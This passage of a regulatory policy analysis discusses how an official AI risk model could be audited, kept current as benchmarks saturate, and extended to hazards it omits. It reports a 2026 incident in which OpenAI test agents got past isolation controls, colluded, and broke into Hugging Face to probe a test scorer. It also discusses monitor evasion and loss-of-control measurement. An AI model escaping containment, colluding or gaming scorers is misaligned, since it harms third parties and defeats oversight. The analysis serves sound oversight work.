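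Incident counts are the easiest of the five inputs to misread. A developer that monitors its systems closely will record more incidents than one that doesn't. METR was somewhat reassured by the incidents that OpenAI found and shared, and would worry more if future systems showed much less misbehaviour, because those systems might have learned to avoid detection. An auditor can partly correct for missed incidents by staging some. If the developer's monitoring catches 15 of 20 staged incidents and records 30 real ones, the true number is probably about 40, provided that real incidents are as easy to notice as staged ones.

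### Ways to check

A public institute can repeat a capability or safeguard test if the developer gives it the right version of the system. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final system and a version without the usual restrictions, along with access to the system's written reasoning. An inspector can use logs to check other inputs, such as how many people used a system and whether its filters were on. Because the developer keeps those logs, the inspector should compare records from different teams or companies.

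Outside evaluators embedded in a company see its systems over months. METR's experience suggests they may be necessary, because an evaluator needs deep access to a company's internal systems to find out whether AI systems are merely learning to evade monitoring. METR says the usual pre-release test can't provide that access.

Access alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law could let evaluators report to the regulator without the company's consent.

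### Proof from the hardware

Sometimes neither side wants to show the other what it has. A public institute wants to keep its questions secret, and a developer won't hand over its weights. Hardware attestation can let them run the test anyway. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. Trask and colleagues describe how it works:

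1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. The chip uses the key to sign a fingerprint of the software in the enclave.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever the parties chose, and shuts down.

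In a pilot published in November 2026, Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate questions that no AI system had processed before. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, decrypted and assessed the answers. A second test used secret questions from Singapore's AI safety institute.

The pilot had weaknesses that would matter to a regulator. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI accepted the set-up without being able to inspect all of it. The method protects both sides as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. But Google was both the developer and the cloud provider here, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. A regulator would want another company to sign and verify it.

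Trask and colleagues give no total cost. They cite an NVIDIA figure that the enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, and say that legal agreements and code review took the most effort. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the overhead on newer chips at 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and did not test whether the protection holds.

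In the older experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, an enclave on ordinary processors instead of AI chips cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that an AI system handles. The same processors without an enclave cost $2.61, and an AI chip cost $0.12. At the highest price, a test of a million tokens would cost $58, which is trivial for a company that sells frontier AI. Size is a harder problem, because the largest AI systems need many machines. Asad and Grunseid used eight chips in one machine, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their method to clusters of machines.

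Attestation can also help with the version problem. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, users can later verify that the system answering them is the one that was tested. But attestation can't show that the test was good or that the system performed as well as it could.

The parties also have to trust the chip maker. For important decisions, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends using hardware from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues caution that more kinds of hardware make a false result harder to produce, but a single broken enclave is then enough to leak the weights or the questions.

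Cryptographic proofs can rely on mathematics instead of trust in the hardware, but Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower. *Sable* (2026) presents such a proof for language systems. Its current form suits only systems with public weights, because the proofs would reveal a closed system's weights.

### What the law requires

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor could confirm that a company followed the test conditions in its own framework without assessing whether those conditions were adequate. California's law provides for a registry of auditors, which can help keep out unqualified ones but doesn't by itself determine what auditors must check.

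On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. Under the regulator-owned design, developers would need a legal duty to admit inspectors, because they would be most tempted to refuse when their results were close to a limit.

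### Facts about the world

The inputs discussed so far are developer inputs, which are facts about an AI system or the company that runs it. The calculation also needs world inputs, such as the number of capable attackers. No developer can verify these, so the public body has to supply them.

A developer may hold some relevant evidence, such as the number of accounts it closed for attempted misuse. But that count leaves out attackers who used another company's system or none at all, and it depends on how well the developer detects misuse. The public body could collect such counts from every developer and combine them with police and intelligence records.

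World inputs also affect the tests. Zhang finds that pre-release risk assessments routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. He proposes describing each attacker in advance by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly commit to a plan before a trial so they can't adjust it to fit the results.

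If each developer chose its trial participants' education, time and budget, two developers could report accurate results that nobody could compare. One might give science graduates three months and $100,000, and the other might give people without a degree two weeks and $1,000. The second developer would probably report less uplift even if both had tested the same AI system, and an auditor who checked every record would find nothing wrong.

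## Can the model be revised as fast as AI changes?

Even if outsiders confirm every number a developer submits, the official calculation can be wrong because it is out of date. AI systems may reach the maximum score on a test, so further gains in ability no longer raise it. The uplift conversion may change, so the same score corresponds to more or less help to an attacker than before. Or attackers and defenders may change their behaviour, so the official attack rates and harm figures are no longer accurate.

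### When AI systems reach the top of a test

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by SaferAI and co-authors, tried to plan for progress by using tests that the AI systems of the time were far from completing and asking experts to estimate the uplift from abilities that no system yet had. A regulator with a table of these estimates wouldn't need to revise it every time AI improved, because officials could read off a higher uplift as test scores rose, until an AI system reached the last row.

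On Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, that took about six months. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the puzzles in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in February 2025. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to represent the best AI of October 2025. It solved 55% of the 37 puzzles Anthropic ran, or 48% if the remaining puzzles are counted as failures. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles in its version of the test on each of ten attempts.

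Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about the best systems. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on it, but on CyberGym, which tests whether a system can reproduce known flaws in real software, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. A regulator that relied on Cybench would have assigned both systems the same uplift. Experts had a similar problem comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, many of the early comparisons used tests on which both systems scored close to the maximum, which obscured Mythos Preview's large lead in developing exploits.

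A test with low scores today may not stay useful for long either. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026 and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. If a legislature had written the original problems into law, it would have had to amend the law to correct them.

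Regulators can switch to harder tests, but AI systems may soon master those too. In Cooling Tower, a simulation from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI system must complete seven steps to attack an industrial control network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 1.4 of them on average, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. CyberScoop later reported that a newer system, Claude Mythos, had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

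### When the same score means something else

SaferAI's experts used hacking tests to estimate abilities that the tests don't measure, such as negotiating a ransom. They noted that this was more reasonable for earlier AI systems, whose abilities tended to rise together. Newer training methods can make a system much better at programming without making it much better at writing. A conversion table based on the older systems would then overstate how much a system with a high hacking score helps someone negotiate a ransom.

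Criminals also change their methods. The Cl0p group used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, but now it increasingly just steals it. Ransom payments also vary widely from year to year. SaferAI and its co-authors therefore expect to update their risk models constantly and to replace some of them.

Defenders adapt too. After the security company Palo Alto Networks began testing Mythos and similar systems, it published advisories covering 26 catalogued vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than five in a typical month. If AI doubles attackers' chance of success and faster repairs halve it, the risk stays the same, but a calculation that tracks only AI systems' scores shows it doubling.

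The parts of an official risk model need to be updated on different timetables. The number of people a given virus would kill probably changes slowly, figures for ransom payments need updating every year, and a test may stay useful for only a few months.

### The arithmetic of delay

If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every T months, a parameter set to today's length will be too low by a factor of 2^(t/T) after t months. With a doubling time of four months, the factor is 2³ = 8 after one year and 2⁶ = 64 after two.

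Published doubling times range from about three to eight months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. A later correction to METR's method lowered recent systems' results by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months. For hacking tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates, made three months apart.

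| Doubling time | Factor after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 2.0 | 17 | 295 |
| 4 months (Anthropic) | 1.7 | 8 | 64 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.6 | 5.9 | 34 |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 1.4 | 3.6 | 13 |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.3 | 2.8 | 8 |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI doesn't know whether this is the start of a faster trend, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the two systems have saturated the tests behind the estimate. A regulator therefore can't set a revision timetable once and rely on it.

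Risk doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to task length, however. In SaferAI's pilot, the longest puzzle took the fastest human team about 47 times as long as the shortest, but experts expected an AI system that could solve it to raise the criminals' chance of success less than threefold. A factor of 8 in task length could mean a much smaller change in expected harm, or a larger one if AI also attracts many new attackers. The factor suggests that parameters describing the current state of AI, such as a baseline that includes last year's systems, may be out of date, but it doesn't show how wrong the official number of deaths would be.

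### How long official revisions take

The precedents discussed earlier differ greatly in speed:

| Revision | Time |
|---|---|
| Basel reforms of December 2017, from agreement to first application | Over 5 years in Canada, 7 in the EU, 9 in the UK; the US has not finished |
| First to second generation of the Eurocodes | About 25 years |
| New scenario for the Federal Reserve's stress test | Every year |
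| Reform of the stress test, from announcement to final rules | 21 months |

The slowest of these examples are poor guides to how long an AI regulator would need to change one number, because the Basel reforms changed the structure of the rules in many countries, and building materials change slowly. The yearly stress test is a better guide, but with a doubling time of four months, a factor of 8 would still build up between yearly updates.

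Ordinary American regulation can be slower still. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the usual procedure, notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to them and publishes the final rule. This process takes several months to several years, and the agency must then generally wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months.

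An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department did so in October 2023, when it waived the normal 30-day wait for a rule that banned sales of certain advanced chips to China.

Legal procedure causes only part of the delay, because someone also has to produce the new numbers. SaferAI's panel needed weeks or months for a single scenario. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. In October, the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintained that the AI Act can keep up with developments and cited help from a scientific panel of 60 experts.

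### The compute threshold

Europe already has a simple test of whether regulators use a power to update rules. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change this threshold by a delegated act, which changes details of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three.

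Fifteen outside experts advised the Commission through a series of studies between September 2024 and June 2025, including one on compute thresholds, according to the editors' note in Vanschoren. An internal note then listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold.

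The EU did amend other parts of the AI Act in 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, partly because the technical standards were late, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An AI regulator that relied on standards bodies to update its risk model's parameters could face similar delays.

A compute threshold can become outdated by covering too many systems or by missing dangerous ones. The US government first used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, when no AI system on the market had reached it (Maldonado, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). Epoch AI projects about 30 notable systems above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the rule may cover many systems that are no longer exceptional. More efficient training also lets developers build equally capable systems with fewer operations,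 so a dangerous system may stay below the threshold. California requires an annual reassessment of its definition, but the reassessment need not lead to a change.

In the 1990s, the US restricted exports of supercomputers according to how many operations per second they could perform. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An official risk model could become obsolete in the same way if the regulator were allowed to change the passing score on a test but not the test itself.

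### Designs for faster revision

A legislature could build faster revision into an official risk model in several ways, each of which has a cost:

| Design | How it would work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates | The regulator reviews every parameter once a year and measurements every three months | Staff spend time on numbers that haven't changed, and fast changes wait for the next date |
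| Automatic review near a ceiling | A review starts when any system scores above 50% | A single surprising result can force a rushed review |
| Expiry clause | A parameter lapses after a year unless the regulator renews it | The regulator needs a fallback, and firms may benefit from delay |
| Temporary safety multiplier | The official uplift rises each month until the next revision | Developers bear the cost of the regulator's delay |
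| Replaceable technical annex | The law fixes the limit and the procedure, while an annex names the tests and parameters | Officials gain power that the legislature would otherwise hold |
| Links between tests | Systems that take both tests show which new score matches an old one | The link may fail if the tests measure different abilities |

A review should start well before AI systems reach the benchmark's ceiling. Starting it at a 50% score on Cybench would have left the regulator at most six months after Claude Sonnet 4.5's result, and starting it at 80% would have left less. The regulator also has to check the scoring, because errors can hide that AI systems have already reached the ceiling. Anthropic, for example, found that it had earlier marked some correct Cybench answers as wrong.

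If an expiry clause leaves developers with no duty once a parameter lapses, they gain by delaying its replacement. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required an agency to set a new compute threshold by 2027 and kept the old one in force if the agency missed the deadline. This approach avoids a gap in the rules but does little to make the agency act.

A multiplier gives developers a reason to want the model revised promptly. Suppose the official calculation puts a system's added risk at 6,000 expected deaths a year, and the multiplier grows by 5% a month. The figure passes the hypothetical limit of 10,000 in the eleventh month (6,000 × 1.05¹¹ ≈ 10,300), and the developer would then have to withhold a system that it could have released with filters a month earlier. The 5% would be a guess about how fast AI improves, so the regulator should describe it as a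 temporary policy choice.

For an annex to work in the United States, Congress would have to state clearly what the agency may change. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws after a 2024 Supreme Court decision. An agency with explicit power to update a compute threshold might not be able to replace compute with another measure.

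### Linking an old test to a new one

If a new test replaces an old one, the regulator doesn't have to discard the experts' conversion table at once. It can run both tests on the same AI systems and work out which scores correspond. In this invented example, the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

| AI system | Old test | Odds on old test | New test | Odds on new test |
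|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.5 | 20% | 0.25 |
| B | 75% | 3 | 33% | 0.5 |
| C | 90% | 9 | 60% | 1.5 |

Each system's odds are six times as high on the old test as on the new one. A duty that began at a score of 80% on the old test, where the odds are 4, should therefore begin at 40% on the new test, where the odds are 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67.

The new test can also separate systems that the old one can't. A system that scores 90% on the new test has 9 to 1 odds of success, which correspond to 54 to 1, or about 98%, on the old test. At that rate, it would be expected to fail less than one puzzle in 40.

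A regulator should link two benchmarks early, before systems reach the maximum score on either one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% on Cybench and 65% on CyberGym, so its odds of success were about 13 times as high on Cybench. But Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, which gives infinite odds and no usable ratio. That leaves one system, which isn't enough to tell whether the ratio holds for others. A regulator could get more data by running CyberGym on older systems, if developers kept them available.

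Linking several tests reduces dependence on any one of them. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests into one scale, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The nearly saturated tests had not shown this difference.

A link between tests can't supply uplift figures for abilities beyond the old table's last row. For those, the regulator has to question experts again or run a new uplift study. The link also assumes that both tests measure the same ability, which is doubtful when one uses puzzles and the other uses flaws in real software. If developers trained their systems for one of the tests, the ratio would change without any change in the danger.

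### Speed against notice

Consultation gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes before they affect anyone, and it gives developers time to plan. A company that spends a year building an AI system can reasonably object if the regulator doubles the official uplift estimate a week before release.

An attacker can use a new ability as soon as it is available. The regulator could therefore tighten a parameter immediately for six months and hold the consultation during that period, but loosen a parameter only after consultation. This would also counter the drift towards leniency that Barr expects from comment periods. But some emergency changes will be wrong, and a company may lose months of sales before the regulator corrects them. A regulator could also renew its emergency rules repeatedly to avoid consultation, so the law should limit renewals.

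### Developers' frameworks also lag

A developer can revise its own risk model without any of these procedures, but developers don't always use this freedom to keep up. OpenAI began rewriting its framework only around the time Astra neared the Critical threshold, when the framework was 16 months old. Developers can also loosen their rules quickly, as xAI and Anthropic did. An official risk model might be slower to change, but a developer couldn't remove a duty from it on its own.

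Capability thresholds are a stronger alternative on this point. A threshold such as Anthropic's for known weapons can outlast many tests because it describes an ability in words. When models reach the maximum score on a test, the regulator needs a new test but not new estimates of attack rates or death tolls. A regulator could also use such a threshold as the fallback when part of its official risk model expires, so that developers would still have a duty if the revision were late.

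## What duties cover hazards the model leaves out?

A regulator can revise an official risk model to cover a hazard only after someone has noticed it. The model adds up the expected harm from a list of scenarios, so a route to harm that isn't on the list adds nothing to the total. A developer whose total is below the limit may still take it as proof that its system is safe.

Some omissions result from sensible choices. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* narrows 560 combinations of actor, target and method to a manageable number by favouring scenarios that are common in historical data and dropping those that seem unrealistic, though it keeps a few novel elements. Hazards that have never occurred are therefore among the most likely to be left out. The paper also acknowledges that breaking an attack into explicit steps will miss some possibilities that an expert might have allowed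 for in a single overall estimate.

Other omissions are harder to avoid. Jackson and colleagues explain that risk assessment developed in industries such as nuclear power, where engineers can specify most failures in advance. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that nobody has listed.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI systems could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Without human direction, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems and data. Most of the activity came from a research system that OpenAI did not intend to release and was running with reduced safeguards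 to find out what it could do.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack's main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. These agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they got them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

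A misuse formula tied to public release would have put this risk at zero, because there was no malicious actor to count and the public had no access to the main system. Adding a scenario for break-ins during testing would have corrected the omission, but it might not have triggered any duty, because the agents obtained only limited private data and nobody is known to have died. The breach matters more as a warning about what a more capable system might do.

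According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its systems were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team saw unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's findings were, and the tests resumed after repairs. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

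This account of the missed warnings depends on OpenAI's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and looked mainly at the week of the attack. They also had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

### How other regulators fill the gap

The risk weights and formulas described earlier are the first "pillar" of the Basel rules. Under the second, each bank must assess all its risks, including those that the formulas omit or underestimate, such as lending too much to one industry or losing money when interest rates rise. Supervisors review the assessment and can require more capital. This works only if supervisors act in time. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had found weaknesses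 at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

The US Clean Air Act combines a list of hazardous substances with a general duty. Sites that hold more than a set amount of a listed substance must file a plan for preventing and handling accidents. Since 1990, the Act has also required anyone who handles extremely hazardous substances, listed or not, to identify the hazards, run a safe site and limit the consequences of any release. An explosion in West, Texas, in 2013 shows why the list was not enough. The fertiliser company there had filed a plan for its ammonia, but ammonium nitrate, which was not on the list, exploded and killed 15 people. The general duty did not prevent the explosion either.

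The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. EPA generally interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. In 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty to settle claims, including that it had withheld evidence about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The company had known since 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby.

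Building codes require structures to survive some damage whatever its cause. In 1968, a gas explosion in one flat brought down a corner of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block in London, and killed four people. The Eurocodes now require that damage from an accident not be out of proportion to its original cause. For many larger buildings, designers can comply by analysing the removal of each supporting column in turn and showing that any collapse stays within a set area.

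| Rule | Who must act | On what evidence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel's second pillar | The bank assesses its risks, and the supervisor decides | The bank's assessment and the supervisor's review | More capital, and in the EU limits on dividends or fines if the bank falls short |
| Clean Air Act general duty | Owner or operator of the site | A hazard that the operator or its industry recognises, and a practical way to reduce it | Orders and civil fines that can exceed $100,000 a day |
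| Toxic Substances Control Act reporting | Companies that make, process or distribute the chemical | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk, even without proof | Daily fines, and criminal penalties for knowing violations |
| Robustness rules for buildings | The designer | A calculation or design features that limit the spread of damage | Refusal of approval, or an order to alter the building |

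Only the building rule works when nobody has recognised the hazard. The designer doesn't need to know whether a gas explosion, a lorry or a bomb will make a column fail.

### How the EU Code looks for further risks

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Measure 2.1 also requires developers to look for others:

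1. The developer lists risks that its system could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health and concentration of power.
2. It takes into account incidents and near misses involving its own and similar systems, as well as information from the AI Office and its scientific panel.
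3. It examines the nature and possible sources of each risk, such as how fast harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Possible sources include a system's tendency to collude with other AI systems.
4. It decides which of these risks are systemic and then treats those like the four named risks.

Testing must also include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. When a developer justifies going ahead, it must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

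These requirements are broad enough to cover agents that collude during a test. But each developer decides what goes on its list, and a developer that searches half-heartedly will find little. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people might misuse their systems. The AI Office receives a description of the search, so it can ask why one developer found a risk that another with a similar system did not.

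The Code covers unreleased systems less well. Developers must assess risks throughout development, but they must give the AI Office a full report only before placing a system on the market. A developer may therefore never write this report for a research system it doesn't release. A near miss involving a similar system can still require a developer to update its report on a system already on the market.

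### Options for AI

An official risk model is meant to replace arguments about judgement with calculations anyone can repeat. Critics could fairly object that adding duties for hazards the model omits would bring those arguments back.

The objection applies most clearly to a general duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps against serious hazards whether or not the official model includes them. Developers could disagree about what is reasonable, and a regulator could settle the question only after an accident. The Clean Air Act suggests a narrower version, in which the regulator must show that the developer or its industry had recognised the hazard and that a practical remedy existed. The late-May observation at OpenAI would be evidence of recognition. AI has few settled industry standards, but the regulator could publish alerts about newly discovered hazards,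 after which no developer could claim to be unaware of them. The law should also state that a passing result in the official calculation is no defence. Some vagueness would remain, but it would affect only hazards outside the calculation.

A duty limited to recognised hazards gives developers a reason not to look for new ones, so it needs an accompanying duty to search for them, such as Measure 2.1.

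Lawmakers can define incident reporting more precisely by listing observable events. A law might require a developer to report within five days whenever an AI system gains unauthorised internet access, uses credentials it wasn't given, or communicates through a forbidden channel. The regulator would then have 30 days to add a scenario to the official model or explain in writing why it won't. Under this rule, the regulator would have had to respond to a report on the late-May observation by early July, about a week before the attack. It might still have misjudged the warning, as OpenAI did, but it could have compared the report with those from other companies.

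The Code already sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. It has no separate deadline for near misses, although they can oblige a developer to reassess its risks. A list of events will omit some that nobody expected, so it needs a general clause like the one in the Toxic Substances Control Act. That clause would be vague, but a developer would only have to send a report in a doubtful case.

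Companies would have many incidents to report. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. At present, outside researchers can investigate only if a company invites them. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew while drafting their report that it might discourage companies from inviting researchers in future. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. A legal duty to report would remove much of this pressure, provided the penalty for not reporting was worse than the consequences of reporting.

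A fixed add-on for unmodelled risk would be the clearest option to apply, because every developer would use the same number, but the regulator would have almost no evidence for choosing that number. Multiplying the official result by 1.5 would leave a result of zero unchanged, and the OpenAI research system's result would have been zero. Adding 500 deaths to every result would bring that system to 500, still below the lowest of the invented limits, while a system with a modelled risk of 700 would rise to 1,200 and need outside-tested filters and stronger security. The add-on would therefore impose extra duties on systems near a limit and miss the research system, which had the hidden hazard.

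The regulator could instead add the margin to the safeguards, as building codes do. Developers would switch off each safeguard in turn in a secure test and show that the others still contain the system. An inspector could check the result without knowing what might cause a safeguard to fail. The test would miss a single weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. Passing it would also be a weaker guarantee than passing a similar test is for a building, since an AI agent that gets past one safeguard can search for the next weak point.

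The remaining option is to let a supervisor impose temporary measures on one developer, such as stricter isolation or a pause in certain tests. This resembles Basel's second pillar and gives officials the most discretion. A company could not predict such an order from the official model, and a government could use one to punish a company it disliked. The law can limit this risk by listing the permitted measures, requiring written reasons and a quick appeal, and ending each order after 90 days unless the regulator has begun to change the official model. The regulator would then have to address the hazard through a rule for every developer or stop treating one developer differently. Supervisors need to hear about problems early to use this power, so it would be of little use without incident reporting.

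### Loss of control

The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Unlike the breach of Hugging Face, this hazard is well known, but nobody knows how to put it into the formula.

One step is easier without a baseline because there is nothing to subtract. But the regulator has no past cases to start from, unlike with ransomware. Touzet and colleagues add that realistic test environments are impractical for AI risk scenarios in general and that the dependence between steps is hard to model.

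Even the unit to count is unclear. The misuse formula counts attempts by attackers. For loss of control, the unit could be each agent, each test or each trained system. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. If it launched 30,000 (an assumed figure), the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were 2.3% of them. But a regulator could not apply that rate to the next 30,000, because the agents did not act independently. They joined the attack after finding messages from other agents, so the 700 are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones.

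*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to measure the risk. The researchers score an AI system on three factors: motives that differ from what people intended, the ability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They measure these factors with 29 sets of tasks and multiply the three scores to get an overall score. They then ran 13 AI systems through 400 simulated cases, such as agents working together to get around restrictions. A system failed a case if it achieved the harmful objective and a weaker AI system reviewing the record afterwards did not notice.

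The correlation between the overall scores and the average failure rates was 0.84. With only 13 systems, the 95% range runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the systems were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. For individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. The researchers also built each scenario from the same components they had scored, one from each factor. Their result is good evidence that short tests of separate tendencies can predict behaviour in longer simulations, but much weaker evidence about real loss of control, which, as Huang and colleagues point out, nobody can safely observe.

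The framework's score is not a probability either, so a system with twice the score of another is not necessarily twice as likely to escape, and no official harm figure could turn the score into expected deaths. The framework can also omit hazards. It tests five motives: curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over humans, and seeking approval. It does not test for cheating to pass a test, the motive that seems to have driven the breach of Hugging Face, although curiosity comes close because it includes exploring beyond the authorised scope.

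A regulator could use such a score as a capability threshold to decide which systems need closer inspection. The regulator should leave loss of control out of the official sum and mark it as "not estimated", so that nobody mistakes the omission for zero risk. Systems above the threshold would have to pass the test in which developers switch off one safeguard at a time. Their developers would also have to submit a safety case, like the one in Anthropic's risk report, for outsiders to review.

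Incident reports could later supply some of the missing numbers. If developers recorded how often agents leave their test environments and how long it takes to stop them, the regulator could estimate the early steps of a loss-of-control scenario from data. It would still have to rely on judgement for the last step, from an escaped system to mass deaths.
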